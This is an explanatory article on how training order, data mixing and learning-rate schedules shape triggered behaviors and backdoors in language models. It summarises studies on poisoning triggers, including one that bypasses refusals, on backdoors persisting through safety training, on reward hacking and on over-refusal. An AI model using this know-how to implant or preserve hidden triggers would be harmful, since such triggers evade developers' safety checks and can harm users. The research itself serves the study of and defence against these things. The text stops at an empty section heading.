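# How Training Order Affects the Strength and Persistence of Triggered Behaviors in Language Models

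## What are triggered behaviors, and what counts as an effect of training order?

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on the prompt and on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A triggered behavior is something the model does when a particular feature of the input, called the trigger, is present, and does not do otherwise. The trigger can be a word, a date or a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation), and it doesn't need any logical connection to the behavior.

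Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) describe a harmless case in *Homeopathic Learning*. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, extra training, after which it answered in German when the name Michael appeared in the prompt. They tested it on ten conversational questions, each asked with the name Michael and also with other names or no name. In the set-up with the strongest effect, 72% of answers were in German when the prompt included Michael, compared with 0% when it included another name or none.

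An unwanted triggered behavior that someone has hidden in a model is usually called a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. Suppose a developer trains a model to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one. An attacker then alters a fraction of the training examples, putting a short phrase before the question and changing the answer to agree with the user. When a user guesses that the capital of Peru is Quito, the trained model still answers Lima, unless the phrase comes before the question, in which case it answers Quito. A tester who doesn't know the phrase won't notice anything wrong, because accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied a more dangerous kind of backdoor, in which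 a model refuses harmful requests unless they come with a trigger.

Conditional behavior can be desirable. Developers want a chat model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so refusal has a trigger too, though "harmful" is much less clearly defined than a name. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports these two behaviors separately. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics, but it handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than recent Claude models had. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) deliberately installs triggers that switch on useful behaviors. Safeguards may therefore be hard to remove for the same reasons backdoors are.

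### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, each starting from the previous stage's checkpoint, or saved set of weights. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) treats training as a sequence of phases, each with its own data and objective.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token in web pages, code, books and papers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens for the Olmo 3 family of models, whose developers published every stage. Next comes midtraining, in which the model still predicts the next token but learns from a smaller, more specialized selection of documents. For Olmo 3, this stage used 100 billion tokens, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. Another 50 or 100 billion tokens then accustomed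 the models to long documents.

At this point the model has a lot of knowledge but little ability to use it on request. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to imitate example answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book by practitioners, says this teaches the model to produce answers in the right form. Preference training then uses pairs of better and worse answers. In one version, developers first fit a separate reward model to human preferences and then train the language model to score well on it. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, describes a simpler method called direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a checker scores its attempts, and training makes the successful kind more likely. RL cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes, so it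 depends heavily on what the model learned in earlier stages.

Developers don't always follow this conventional sequence. For the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team went straight from midtraining to RL, trained five specialist copies, merged their weights into one model and only then ran SFT. For the smallest, they alternated RL on mathematics with RL on code for two rounds. Developers often omit preference training from models built for reasoning and agent work, according to *What Broke & Why*. Stages can also overlap. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, deliberately put instruction data and written-out reasoning into midtraining. A claim that a behavior "entered during SFT" therefore means little unless we know what came before and after SFT in that model.

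Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small low-rank addition to them, which takes far less memory. Clarke and colleagues used LoRA for all their language models and full fine-tuning only for a small image classifier, which showed the same basic effect.

### Measuring a triggered behavior

The activation rate is the share of trigger-containing prompts that produce the behavior. Security papers call it the attack success rate. Leakage is the share of prompts without the trigger that produce the behavior. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of prompts with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally. Persistence is how much of the activation rate remains after a stated amount and kind of further training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) computes it as the activation rate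 after further training divided by the rate before.

The table applies these measures to two imaginary models that answer in German when a certain name appears. All the numbers are invented. Both models receive the same further training on ordinary English conversations.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation rate | 900 of 1,000 = 90% | 900 of 1,000 = 90% |
| Leakage | 10 of 1,000 = 1% | 200 of 1,000 = 20% |
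| Near-trigger accuracy | 950 of 1,000 = 95% | 700 of 1,000 = 70% |
| Activation rate after further training | 270 of 1,000 = 27% | 810 of 1,000 = 81% |
| Persistence | 27 ÷ 90 = 30% | 81 ÷ 90 = 90% |

The two models have equal activation, but they differ in other ways. Model A's German responses are specific to the trigger but wear off quickly, while Model B keeps its triggered behavior but also answers a fifth of ordinary prompts in German. Model B's persistence score may also be somewhat misleading, because a model that answered everything in German, before and after the further training, would score 100% on both activation and persistence without having a triggered behavior. Persistence should therefore be reported with leakage measured at the same time.

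Papers define "clean accuracy" differently. Souly and colleagues use it for the share of untriggered outputs in which the model does not switch language, which is 100% minus leakage. In *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025), it means how well the model performs its task on unpoisoned data. A model that answered every untriggered geography question correctly but switched to German each time would have perfect clean accuracy in the survey's sense and 100% leakage.

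Near-trigger accuracy is also worth measuring separately. In one of the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, training a model to switch languages on a trigger left its behavior on untriggered text unchanged but made it react to some lookalike triggers, until further ordinary pretraining soon corrected the error. Tests of refusal use lookalikes too. XSTest, which *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses, has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble unsafe requests, and refusing a safe one counts as an error. Souly and colleagues found that fine-tuning a Llama model made it extend refusal, a wanted behavior, to more of the harmless XSTest questions, with or without a backdoor. It refused 6% of them before fine-tuning, 39% after fine-tuning with a backdoor, and 29% after fine-tuning without one.

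Persistence is harder to define than the other measures because activation changes over the course of later training, and a single number can't capture that change. Souly and colleagues implanted a language switch using three data mixtures, all of which reached nearly full activation, and then continued training on clean text. Activation under one mixture fell faster than under another at first, but was higher after 3,000 steps. Persistence also depends on the later training data. The useful triggers in *Backdoor4Good* often survived more tuning on general instructions but could weaken when the new data were code. Low activation also doesn't show whether further training erased the behavior or only suppressed it.

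### Three things that go by the name of order

"Training order" can refer to the sequence of examples within a stage. A developer might shuffle triggered and ordinary examples together, or put all the triggered ones in a block at the start or the end. A deliberate sequence, such as from easy to hard, is called a curriculum.

Training order can also refer to the stage at which a behavior is introduced, such as pretraining rather than SFT. To study this, Souly and colleagues took checkpoints from about a quarter, half and nearly all of the way through one model's pretraining and trained each on the same amount of triggered text.

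Training order can also refer to the training that comes after a model has learned the behavior. In *Sleeper Agents*, for example, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) put backdoors into models and then tested whether safety training removed them.

Changing one of these usually changes the others. Moving a behavior from SFT back into pretraining changes the stage, but it also adds a great deal of later training and probably changes the format of the examples and the size of the weight updates. If the behavior is then weaker, any of these changes could be responsible. The same problem exists on a smaller scale within a single stage, because anything in the first block is followed by the rest of that stage's training.

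### A test for a true order effect

A comparison isolates the effect of training order if both models are trained on the same examples, for the same number of steps and at the same learning rates, and only the order of the examples differs. A step is one update of the model's weights on a batch of examples, and the learning rate controls the size of that update. Few published studies meet these conditions, often because they were designed to answer a different question.

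Many studies change the training examples as well as their order. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) finishes pretraining one copy of a one-billion-parameter model on general web text and another on safety data, then gives both identical later training. Any difference between them reflects the content of the last portion of pretraining as well as its position. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares models that were trained on some later-stage data early on with models that weren't. This is good evidence about the value of early exposure, but it isn't a pure reordering because the models were trained on different data at that early point.

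*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) shows one way to separate the effect of order from the effect of filtering. A curriculum that saves the hardest texts for last also filters them out if training stops early. The experimenters therefore took the texts that a curriculum had used up to its best checkpoint, shuffled them and trained again. The shuffled selection beat a random sample of the full dataset, which is the benefit of filtering. Training on the same selection in curriculum order did better still, and that additional gain is due to order.

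The number of training steps also has to be controlled for. Clarke and colleagues found that adding ordinary examples to a fixed set of triggered ones strengthened the German response. Adding examples changes the content of training rather than its order, and it also lengthens training, so they trained on the triggered examples alone for as many steps as the largest mixture. The model still never answered in German, which rules out the extra steps as the explanation.

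The learning rate is the subtlest condition because most developers lower it as training proceeds. Even if two runs use the same schedule, an example that appears early in one run and late in the other will have a higher learning rate in the first. Using a constant rate removes this problem.

The cleanest test of training order among these studies does not involve a trigger. In *A helps B while B hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on question types generated from neuroscience papers. Each run trained on two question types in separate blocks, and a partner run swapped the blocks but kept the same examples, steps and random seed. They then measured accuracy on a third question type. Training on critiques of methods first and definitions last gave 9.6 percentage points more accuracy on multi-step questions than the reverse order, and the gap was similar in a smaller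 and a larger model. Of the eight pairs they tried on the four-billion-parameter model, three showed an effect distinguishable from zero, and two of those three contradicted their prediction about which block should come last. With three seeds per order, they could not detect effects much below two points, so they treat the other five pairs as unresolved, not as evidence that order is irrelevant. When they kept the learning rate constant, the 9.6-point gap grew to 15.1 points because updates during the last block were no longer scaled down.

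Results from pretraining are similarly patchy. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that one curriculum improved accuracy on one kind of question grammar by about nine points on average but did not help the largest model tested, and that the differences were concentrated in a few grammatical abilities. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026), which swaps the order of whole blocks of training data, models that saw code, mathematics or other languages before English had a higher prediction error on English than models that began with English, even though they had seen English more recently.

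The closest to a proper test of training order for triggered behaviors is a fine-tuning experiment by Souly and colleagues, who placed triggered examples at the start, at the end or throughout. At a constant learning rate, spreading the examples throughout produced the highest activation. Placing them at the end did about as well if there were enough of them, and placing them at the start mostly failed because the ordinary fine-tuning that followed weakened the behavior. When the learning rate instead declined towards zero, spreading the examples out still worked, but placing them at the end failed too. The end position failed because the last updates were small, but someone who had run only this second version might have concluded that models learn triggers poorly late in training.

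## Why can the same data in a different order produce a different model?

Each training update starts from the weights that earlier updates produced. The same batch can therefore change the model differently depending on what came before it, even with only two training steps.

### Two batches in two orders

Let θ stand for all the model's weights, and L_A(θ) for its loss, or error, on batch A. The gradient g_A lists how quickly that loss rises as each weight increases. A step of gradient descent on batch A changes the weights from θ to θ − η g_A, where η is the learning rate. The gradient also changes as the weights change. Each entry of the Hessian H_A gives the rate at which one entry of g_A changes as one weight increases, so the Hessian is large where the loss curves sharply.

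Suppose training starts at θ₀ and takes batch A first. When batch B arrives, the weights have already moved by −η g_A, so the gradient on B is no longer g_B but approximately

g_B − η H_B g_A

*The Order Is The Message* (2026) calls g_B the content term, because it is the gradient B would have produced without A, and the remainder the entanglement term. Taking the second step gives

θ_AB ≈ θ₀ − η g_A − η g_B + η² H_B g_A

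The opposite order gives the same expression with the last term changed:

θ_BA ≈ θ₀ − η g_A − η g_B + η² H_A g_B

Subtracting one from the other leaves

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

with every gradient and Hessian measured at θ₀. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, proves that the error in this approximation shrinks as η³ if the losses are smooth. Mathematicians call the expression in parentheses a Lie bracket, and Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya (2025), in *Commute Your Domains*, had already used it to study data order in bilingual pretraining. It is zero if neither step changes the other batch's gradient, or if the two changes happen to be equal. It is large if the loss is sharply curved in the directions in which the other batch moves the weights.

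For example, suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 5, and the learning rate is 0.1. Each batch's loss is half the squared distance between the weight and a target, which is 0 for batch A and 10 for batch B. Training on A and then B moves the weight to 4.5 and then 5.05. Training on B and then A moves it to 5.5 and then 4.95. The final weights differ by 0.1, exactly what the formula gives, and each is slightly closer to the target of the last batch than to the other target.

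With 20 steps per batch, the weight ends at about 8.9 if all the A steps come first and about 1.1 if all the B steps come first. If the steps alternate, it ends at about 5.26 or 4.74, depending on which batch starts. Every run uses the same 40 steps, but changing which batch goes first shifts the result by nearly 8 when the steps are in blocks and by about 0.5 when they alternate.

*On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (2023) extends this calculation to many steps. There is one Hessian-gradient term for every pair of an earlier and a later batch, so the number of terms grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. When the data come in blocks, every A precedes every B and the order terms add up, whereas shuffling puts about half the pairs in each order, so much of the effect cancels. The two-step formula explains where order effects come from, but it soon becomes inaccurate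 and can't predict their size after long training. For the 20-step blocks above, it predicts a gap of 40, which is four times the distance between the two targets.

Sweeney tested how well the formula predicts which order is better. Multiplying the bracket by the gradient of the loss on a third dataset estimates which order will give the lower loss on that dataset. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, after one step on each of two sources, the prediction was right in 98.1% of SFT cases and 98.9% of DPO cases. After 20 steps on each source, accuracy fell to 73.1% for SFT and 72.2% for DPO. The experiments trained only a small part of the model's final layer.

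Most language-model training uses the optimizer AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients, and the prediction was much weaker with it. On a Llama model with 20 steps per source, the prediction was right 81.5% of the time with plain gradient descent and 57.1% with AdamW, compared with 50% for guessing. *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (Piontkovskaya and Nikolenko, 2026) points out that an optimizer with memory can add an order effect proportional to η instead of η². With momentum, for example, the optimizer reuses part of the first batch's gradient at the second step, but training may end before it can reuse the second batch's.

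Piontkovskaya and Nikolenko also measured the bracket directly, mostly in models with LoRA adapters. When they used the same batches for the prediction and the updates, the measured difference in weights matched the formula almost perfectly, with a median ratio of 1.002. The learning rate at which order began to matter varied by three orders of magnitude across models and pairs of tasks. In three smaller models, full fine-tuning was typically about four times as sensitive to order as LoRA. In a harder test, they estimated the bracket on one sample, trained on a second and measured the losses on a third. The prediction was less accurate than assuming that order had no effect. Most cases also fell outside the planned range of step sizes, which invalidated the whole test under rules they had set in advance. There is therefore good evidence that the mechanism exists, but no reliable way to calculate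 in advance whether triggered examples should come first or last.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Training in long blocks can bias a model towards recent data and, in extreme cases, make it lose what it learned earlier. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen described a small network that had learned to add one to a number but rapidly lost that ability when they trained it only on adding two. The network used the same weights for both sets of problems, and the second block provided no training signal to keep the old answers.

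Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, give the same explanation for networks that learn task A and then task B: training on B changes weights that A needs. Their remedy, elastic weight consolidation, makes those weights harder to move. While training on B, it minimizes

L_B(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − a_i)²

Here θ_i is the current value of weight i, and a_i is its value at the end of training on A. F_i, taken from the Fisher information, estimates how strongly that weight affects the model's predictions on A. The constant λ sets how much keeping A matters relative to learning B, and Σ_i adds up the penalty over all the weights. The penalty lets weights that hardly affect A change freely, but pulls the ones that matter for A back toward their old values, more strongly the further they move.

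The penalty is closely related to the Hessian in the two-step formula. At the end of training on A, the gradient of A's loss is close to zero, so a small change to the weights raises that loss mainly through curvature. The values F_i approximate this curvature one weight at a time, which gives the optimizer a rough estimate of A's loss without A's data, whereas replay supplies the data itself.

In a replication with the same title, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) tested the penalty on sequences of digit-recognition tasks with scrambled or rotated images. It reduced forgetting considerably compared with ordinary training, but made the model slightly worse at learning the new tasks.

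Unlike these old tasks, a triggered behavior may not compete with the data a model is trained on later. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) models old and new behavior as two bell curves that share a fixed amount of probability. In that model, SFT on new data alone drives the old behavior's share to zero, because any probability left on the old curve makes the new data less likely. But if the old behavior appears only with a trigger and the new data contain no trigger, the two don't compete on any prompt, so a model can in principle fit the new data perfectly and keep the triggered behavior. In practice, the behavior may still weaken, because the model uses many of the same weights for prompts with and without the trigger. How much it weakens depends on which weights the later data change, so it can't be predicted from the amount of later training alone.

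### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

Recent studies have found that how much a language model forgets depends on the training method as well as the data. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either SFT or RL on the same prompts. They then tested abilities the training did not target, including general knowledge, instruction following and coding. A run can forget less simply because it learned less, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method could reach. RL improved the new skill with almost no loss of other abilities. SFT reached similar performance on the new skill only when other abilities declined, and in mathematics even small gains came with a sharp drop.

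Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model's outputs. They measured this with KL divergence, which is zero if two models give the same probabilities to every answer and grows as those probabilities diverge. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on prompts from the new task, which accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image classifier. In the classifier, the size of the weight change was a much poorer predictor.

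The classifier had to name any digit that was odd or even to match the one pictured, so for a 4, "2" and "8" were both correct. SFT trained the network to give whichever correct labels the experimenters had picked, while RL reinforced correct answers the network already tended to give. When Shenfeld and colleagues instead calculated the correct labels that required the least change and used those for SFT, SFT forgot less than RL. RL's advantage here came from the solution it reached, which SFT could also reach with the right labels.

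Unlike SFT, RL also lowers the probability of wrong answers, so the study tested whether this explained the result. A version of RL that learned only from correct answers retained old skills about as well as the full method. A method that lowered the probability of wrong answers but drew its examples from other sources forgot about as much as SFT. The important factor was on-policy training, in which a model learns from answers it generates itself as training proceeds. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. In its experiments, SFT on answers that the original model had generated before training still caused severe forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each epoch, or pass through the data, reduced it.

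Later work has mostly supported the difference between RL and SFT, but not always the explanation. *GFT* (2026) reports that SFT moved the model further in KL divergence and caused more forgetting. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), however, the RL model kept more of its earlier ability despite a larger KL divergence. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compares two models that had drifted almost equally by another measure of distance. The one trained by SFT kept 83% of its earlier performance, while the one that learned from a teacher's feedback on its own answers kept 95%. Those experiments were small, but they make it hard to argue that any single measure of distance always predicts forgetting.

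The source of the examples matters for SFT too. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used answers from a large Qwen3 model to train a smaller Qwen3 model and a Gemma model. Forgetting was much broader in the Gemma model, whose answers presumably resembled the large Qwen3 model's less. The smaller Qwen3 model trained by SFT beat the RL models on one difficult science benchmark outside its training data.

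For triggered behaviors, the most relevant objection is that the distance depends on which prompts are used to measure it. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on forgetting that depends on how far the model's outputs move on prompts from the old task. The usual RL penalty keeps the model's outputs close to its earlier ones only on prompts from the current task, which protects the old task only if the two sets of prompts are similar. If a trigger is absent from all the current prompts, measurements on them would reveal little about what the model does when the trigger appears. It would be reasonable to expect RL on untriggered prompts to disturb a triggered behavior less than SFT does, but these experiments measured ordinary skills and didn't test that.

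### What a changing learning rate does

The two-step derivation used the same learning rate for both batches. The learning rate usually declines during training, so a batch's position also affects how much it influences the final model.

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, give a formula for this under AdamW. At each step, the optimizer adds an update and also shrinks the existing weights slightly, which is known as weight decay. The share of update i that remains in the final weights is

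c_i = η_i λ × (1 − η_{i+1} λ) × (1 − η_{i+2} λ) × … × (1 − η_T λ)

where η_i is the learning rate at step i, T is the last step and λ now stands for the strength of weight decay. The first factor gives the size at which the update enters, and the others give how much of it survives later shrinking. At a constant rate, the latest updates have the greatest weight. If the rate falls towards zero, the last updates enter at a tiny size while the earliest have had the longest time to shrink, so the greatest weight lies somewhere in between. Early data also lose influence in a way the formula leaves out, because an update that suited the model's weights at the time may no longer suit them later.

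Bergsma and colleagues trained ten copies of a 610-million-parameter model, placing the same code-rich data in a different tenth of each run. The learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training. The final model predicted code best when the code-rich data came just before the drop. It did worse when the data came after the drop, even though the ordinary training loss fell rapidly in that period.

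The learning rate schedule can reverse which order is better. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 runs that added a fixed amount of mathematical text to the later training of pretrained models. When the learning rate fell throughout this period, introducing the mathematics earlier, mixed with general web text, worked better than saving it for a final block. When the rate stayed constant, the final block worked better. The best results came from keeping the rate high when the mathematics was introduced and lowering it only near the end.

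Earlier attempts to save the best data for last probably suffered from this problem. *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (Luo, Sun et al., 2025) reports that sorting texts from low to high quality clearly beat shuffling when the learning rate was constant, but that most of the advantage disappeared when the rate declined on a standard schedule. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) similarly reports that adding more curated data in the last tenth of training helped when the learning rate had stayed high until then, but hurt slightly when it had been falling gradually throughout.

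According to *Straight to Zero* (2025), models fitted the last batches especially closely when their learning rate stayed constant or fell only to a tenth of its peak, but not when it fell to zero. A behavior introduced at the end of a constant-rate run may therefore look strong partly because no later training has weakened it yet.

Learning rate schedules may also affect how a model responds to the next stage of training. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of one and eight billion parameters with and without lowering the learning rate. The models trained without this decay performed better after supervised fine-tuning. They link this to the sharpness of the minima the models reached. Lowering the rate left models in sharper minima, where the loss rises steeply if the weights move. Their evidence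 is about how well models learn new tasks, and it doesn't show whether a triggered behavior lasts longer in a flatter minimum.

The reversal that Souly and colleagues saw with triggered examples at the end of fine-tuning is not specific to triggers, because data order and learning rate interact in the same way when developers add ordinary text late in pretraining.

### Traces of when a model learned something

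Training order affects a model's final weights and can sometimes be recovered from them. *Commutator Memory* (2026) proves that an observer can tell from the resulting weights which of two sufficiently small updates came first. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) found a much easier-to-read trace of order in a model's activations after several stages of fine-tuning.

Researchers took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a made-up alias, so that the model couldn't answer from its earlier training. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another. They then asked the model about the aliases, using a question format it had not been trained on, and recorded its activations, the numbers passed between its layers. In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the average activations for the six groups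 lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training.

A simple classifier reading those activations could tell people in the first group from people in the last with about 90% accuracy, including people the classifier had not been trained on. When the model learned all six groups together from the start, the classifier did no better than chance, so the result didn't come merely from having different groups. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also controlled for the size of the activations and for several measures of the model's confidence, and neither fully explained the classifier's accuracy.

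The trace seems to reflect more than recency. Retraining on an old group moved that group to the most recent end of the line, but training on one group for longer also moved it in that direction. After 30 more epochs on all six groups mixed together, the classifier still reached about 63% in the main version of the experiment, even though the model had by then seen every group equally recently.

In another version, every person appeared in both stages, with different questions about them in each. The classifier could identify which stage a question came from only about 60% of the time, and this weaker signal disappeared after mixed training. The lasting trace was therefore tied to the people rather than to individual training examples.

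The model could also learn to use this information. After extra training on questions about which of two stages had taught it an alias, it answered correctly for about 80% of new aliases. That doesn't show that models use such information without the extra training. The experiments also used fairly artificial facts and models with at most eight billion parameters. They suggest that training a triggered behavior in a late, separate stage could leave a detectable trace, and that later mixed training might not remove it. But detecting the trace wouldn't establish that the trigger still produces the behavior, or that the trace causes it.

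### What deliberate orderings have achieved

If order affects the final model, some orders may work better than others. One idea is to start with easy material. Elman argued for "starting small" in 1993, and Bengio and colleagues named the approach "curriculum learning" in 2009. They reported benefits from showing a network simple shapes before more varied ones, and from training a small language model on common words before adding rarer ones.

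Results at larger scale are mixed. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* is one of the more careful tests because every run used the same texts and only their order changed. It trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens each. One ordering sorted texts by verb variety, from least to most, another by word frequency, and a third by the age at which people typically learn the words. A random order served as the comparison.

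The study tested grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which a model should assign the higher probability to the grammatical sentence. The verb ordering produced its nine-point average gain on one test of questions and clauses with "what". A pair in this test might contrast "He saw the cake that she baked" with "He saw what she baked the cake". The frequency ordering lowered accuracy by about 14 points on a test of phrases such as "at most two". Accuracy changed by three to five points on a few other tests and barely changed on most. Ordering by age had no consistent effect.

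The two large figures are likely to be exaggerated because they are the most striking results from many comparisons. The experimenters repeated training runs only for the two smallest model sizes, and the nine-point gain came mainly from models of up to 70 million parameters. An additional comparison at one billion parameters showed only small differences in training stability.

In a smaller check, reversing the verb ordering removed its late advantage in accuracy, so sorting alone can't explain the benefit. But sorting by verbs or word frequency also changed when the model saw code, scientific abstracts and web pages. Because all the runs kept the original learning-rate schedule, sorting also changed the learning rate applied to each kind of text. The study therefore shows that order has an effect, but it doesn't isolate linguistic difficulty as the cause.

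Like the abilities those grammar tests measure, a triggered behavior is narrow and depends on a small part of the data, so it could change considerably while average benchmark scores stay the same. A finding that curricula barely affect general benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that order won't affect a triggered behavior.

However, the grammar results don't show which order would strengthen a triggered behavior, because none of the curricula separated prompts with a cue from otherwise similar prompts without it. The experiments also didn't measure leakage or persistence. Order can still matter in larger models, even though the gain was missing at 410 million parameters. Siboni and Rostami found their 9.6-point gap in a model about ten times larger, which they trained on blocks of closely related questions instead of a sorted web corpus.

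## Is a trigger learned better when triggered and ordinary examples are mixed or separated?

A model may need ordinary examples in the same training set to learn a trigger at all. The clearest evidence comes from the model that answered Michael in German, even though its training data contained no German words. Clarke and colleagues told one copy of Qwen3-8B, the teacher, to answer only in German. They then had it continue lists of numbers for prompts containing the name Michael, and kept only the responses that were plain lists of integers. The original model wrote similar lists for prompts with other names or no name. These contrast examples had the same task and format as the triggered ones, but neither the trigger nor the behavior. They then trained a fresh copy of the model, the student, on the lists. In subliminal learning, a student can pick up a teacher's traits from such data if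 both start from the same weights.

After training on 5,000 triggered lists alone, the student never answered in German, even when a prompt contained the name Michael. Adding 100,000 contrast lists to the same 5,000 produced the 72% activation rate described earlier. Neither more triggered lists nor extra training steps could replace the contrast lists. With 100,000 triggered lists and no contrast lists, the rate of German answers was at most 4% in every run, and German answers were about as common for names the student had never seen as for Michael.

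Clarke and colleagues also kept the dataset at 30,000 lists and varied the share that carried the trigger. The activation rate was zero when no lists were triggered, rose to 58.7% when 30% were, and fell to zero when all were. The exact peak is uncertain, because a second set of runs gave 36.7% at the same share and peaked when 35% of lists were triggered. Repeating examples was unnecessary, since students that saw each of about a million lists once reached 84%, slightly more than students trained for the same number of steps on a smaller set repeated ten times.

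### The same effect without hidden signals

Because number lists are an unusual way to teach German, Clarke and colleagues also tried behaviors that don't depend on a teacher model. In one experiment, the triggered examples showed a user named Michael asking for a bird species and receiving an obsolete name from Audubon's *Birds of America*. In the contrast examples, users with other names received bird names from the same book that are still current. The researchers then asked the models general questions about topics such as energy and immigration. With 600 triggered examples alone, 8.1% of Qwen3-8B's answers to Michael sounded as if they came from the 19th century. Adding 20,000 contrast examples raised this to 71.9%, and a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, reached 77.3%. Answers to users with other names rarely changed.

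The language model that judged these answers was lenient. A person checked 220 of the Gemma answers it had flagged and found a coherent 19th-century persona in only 55.5%. Many of the others contained just a few archaic fragments. The true rates are probably lower, but the fragments also appeared only with the name Michael, so the checks don't undermine the link with the trigger.

A third experiment used examples of reward hacking, in which an assistant games the grading criterion instead of doing the task well. Each example came with an inoculation prompt, a system prompt used during training to request the unwanted behavior so that the model won't show it without the prompt. The contrast examples were the model's own honest answers to similar tasks, under a normal system prompt. Clarke and colleagues then measured how often the model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Under the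 inoculation prompt, the rate was 6.7% after training on the triggered examples alone and 15.7% after training on a mixture of triggered and contrast examples, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. Under the normal prompt, the rate stayed near the untrained model's.

This effect is much smaller than the other two, and the 15.7% is slightly inflated because it comes from the best of several checkpoints in each run. The effect is also less specific, since a system prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt but didn't mention reward hacking produced harmful answers about 10% of the time, twice the untrained rate. But every run had the same number of examples and steps, so extra training can't explain the difference.

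The last experiment trained a small network to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The triggered examples were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label, 7. The training set also included correctly labeled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. When the experimenters later put the patch on 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. After they added correctly labeled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set, the network classified 60.5% of the patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7, and almost never made this mistake without the patch.

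The results on digits from 0 to 4 help explain why. Without contrast examples, the network classified nearly all the patched digits as 7, but it also classified 83.5% of the unpatched ones as 7. It had mostly learned to label low digits as 7, which doesn't help with a patched 9. Adding contrast examples left the patch as the only feature that predicted the label.

### Which ordinary examples work?

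The trigger was essential. When Clarke and colleagues removed all names from the number lists, German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried, including some where more than 90% of answers had been in German.

The contrast examples also had to resemble the triggered ones. Replacing all the contrast lists with general instructions and answers reduced German responses to zero. Replacing half of them lowered the rate from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who wrote the replacement answers. In the bird experiment, the best contrast examples gave the modern names of the same birds, so the triggered and ordinary answers differed in little except the age of the names. When the contrast examples were general instructions, the effect again did not appear.

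Reward hacking was a partial exception. Adding general instructions from the Alpaca dataset still raised the rate of harmful answers to 9.7%, but adding mathematics problems left it at 6%, no higher than with triggered examples alone. Perhaps the general instructions are similar enough to the short writing and coding tasks in the reward-hacking data to provide some contrast.

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues kept the training examples fixed and changed only the prompts that accompanied the safe ones. Putting all the safe examples under one neutral prompt reduced leakage modestly. Spreading them over several kinds of prompt reduced it further, including on kinds of prompt that were absent from training. Safe examples that all use one kind of prompt cover only one context in which the behavior should not appear.

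Contrast examples sometimes only narrow a behavior that the model can learn without them, as they did for the digits from 0 to 4. Clarke and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on risky financial advice, and without any contrast data it gave harmful answers to all sorts of questions. When they attached a trigger to the advice and added ordinary examples without the trigger, the model gave harmful answers only when the trigger was present.

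### The ridge-regression account

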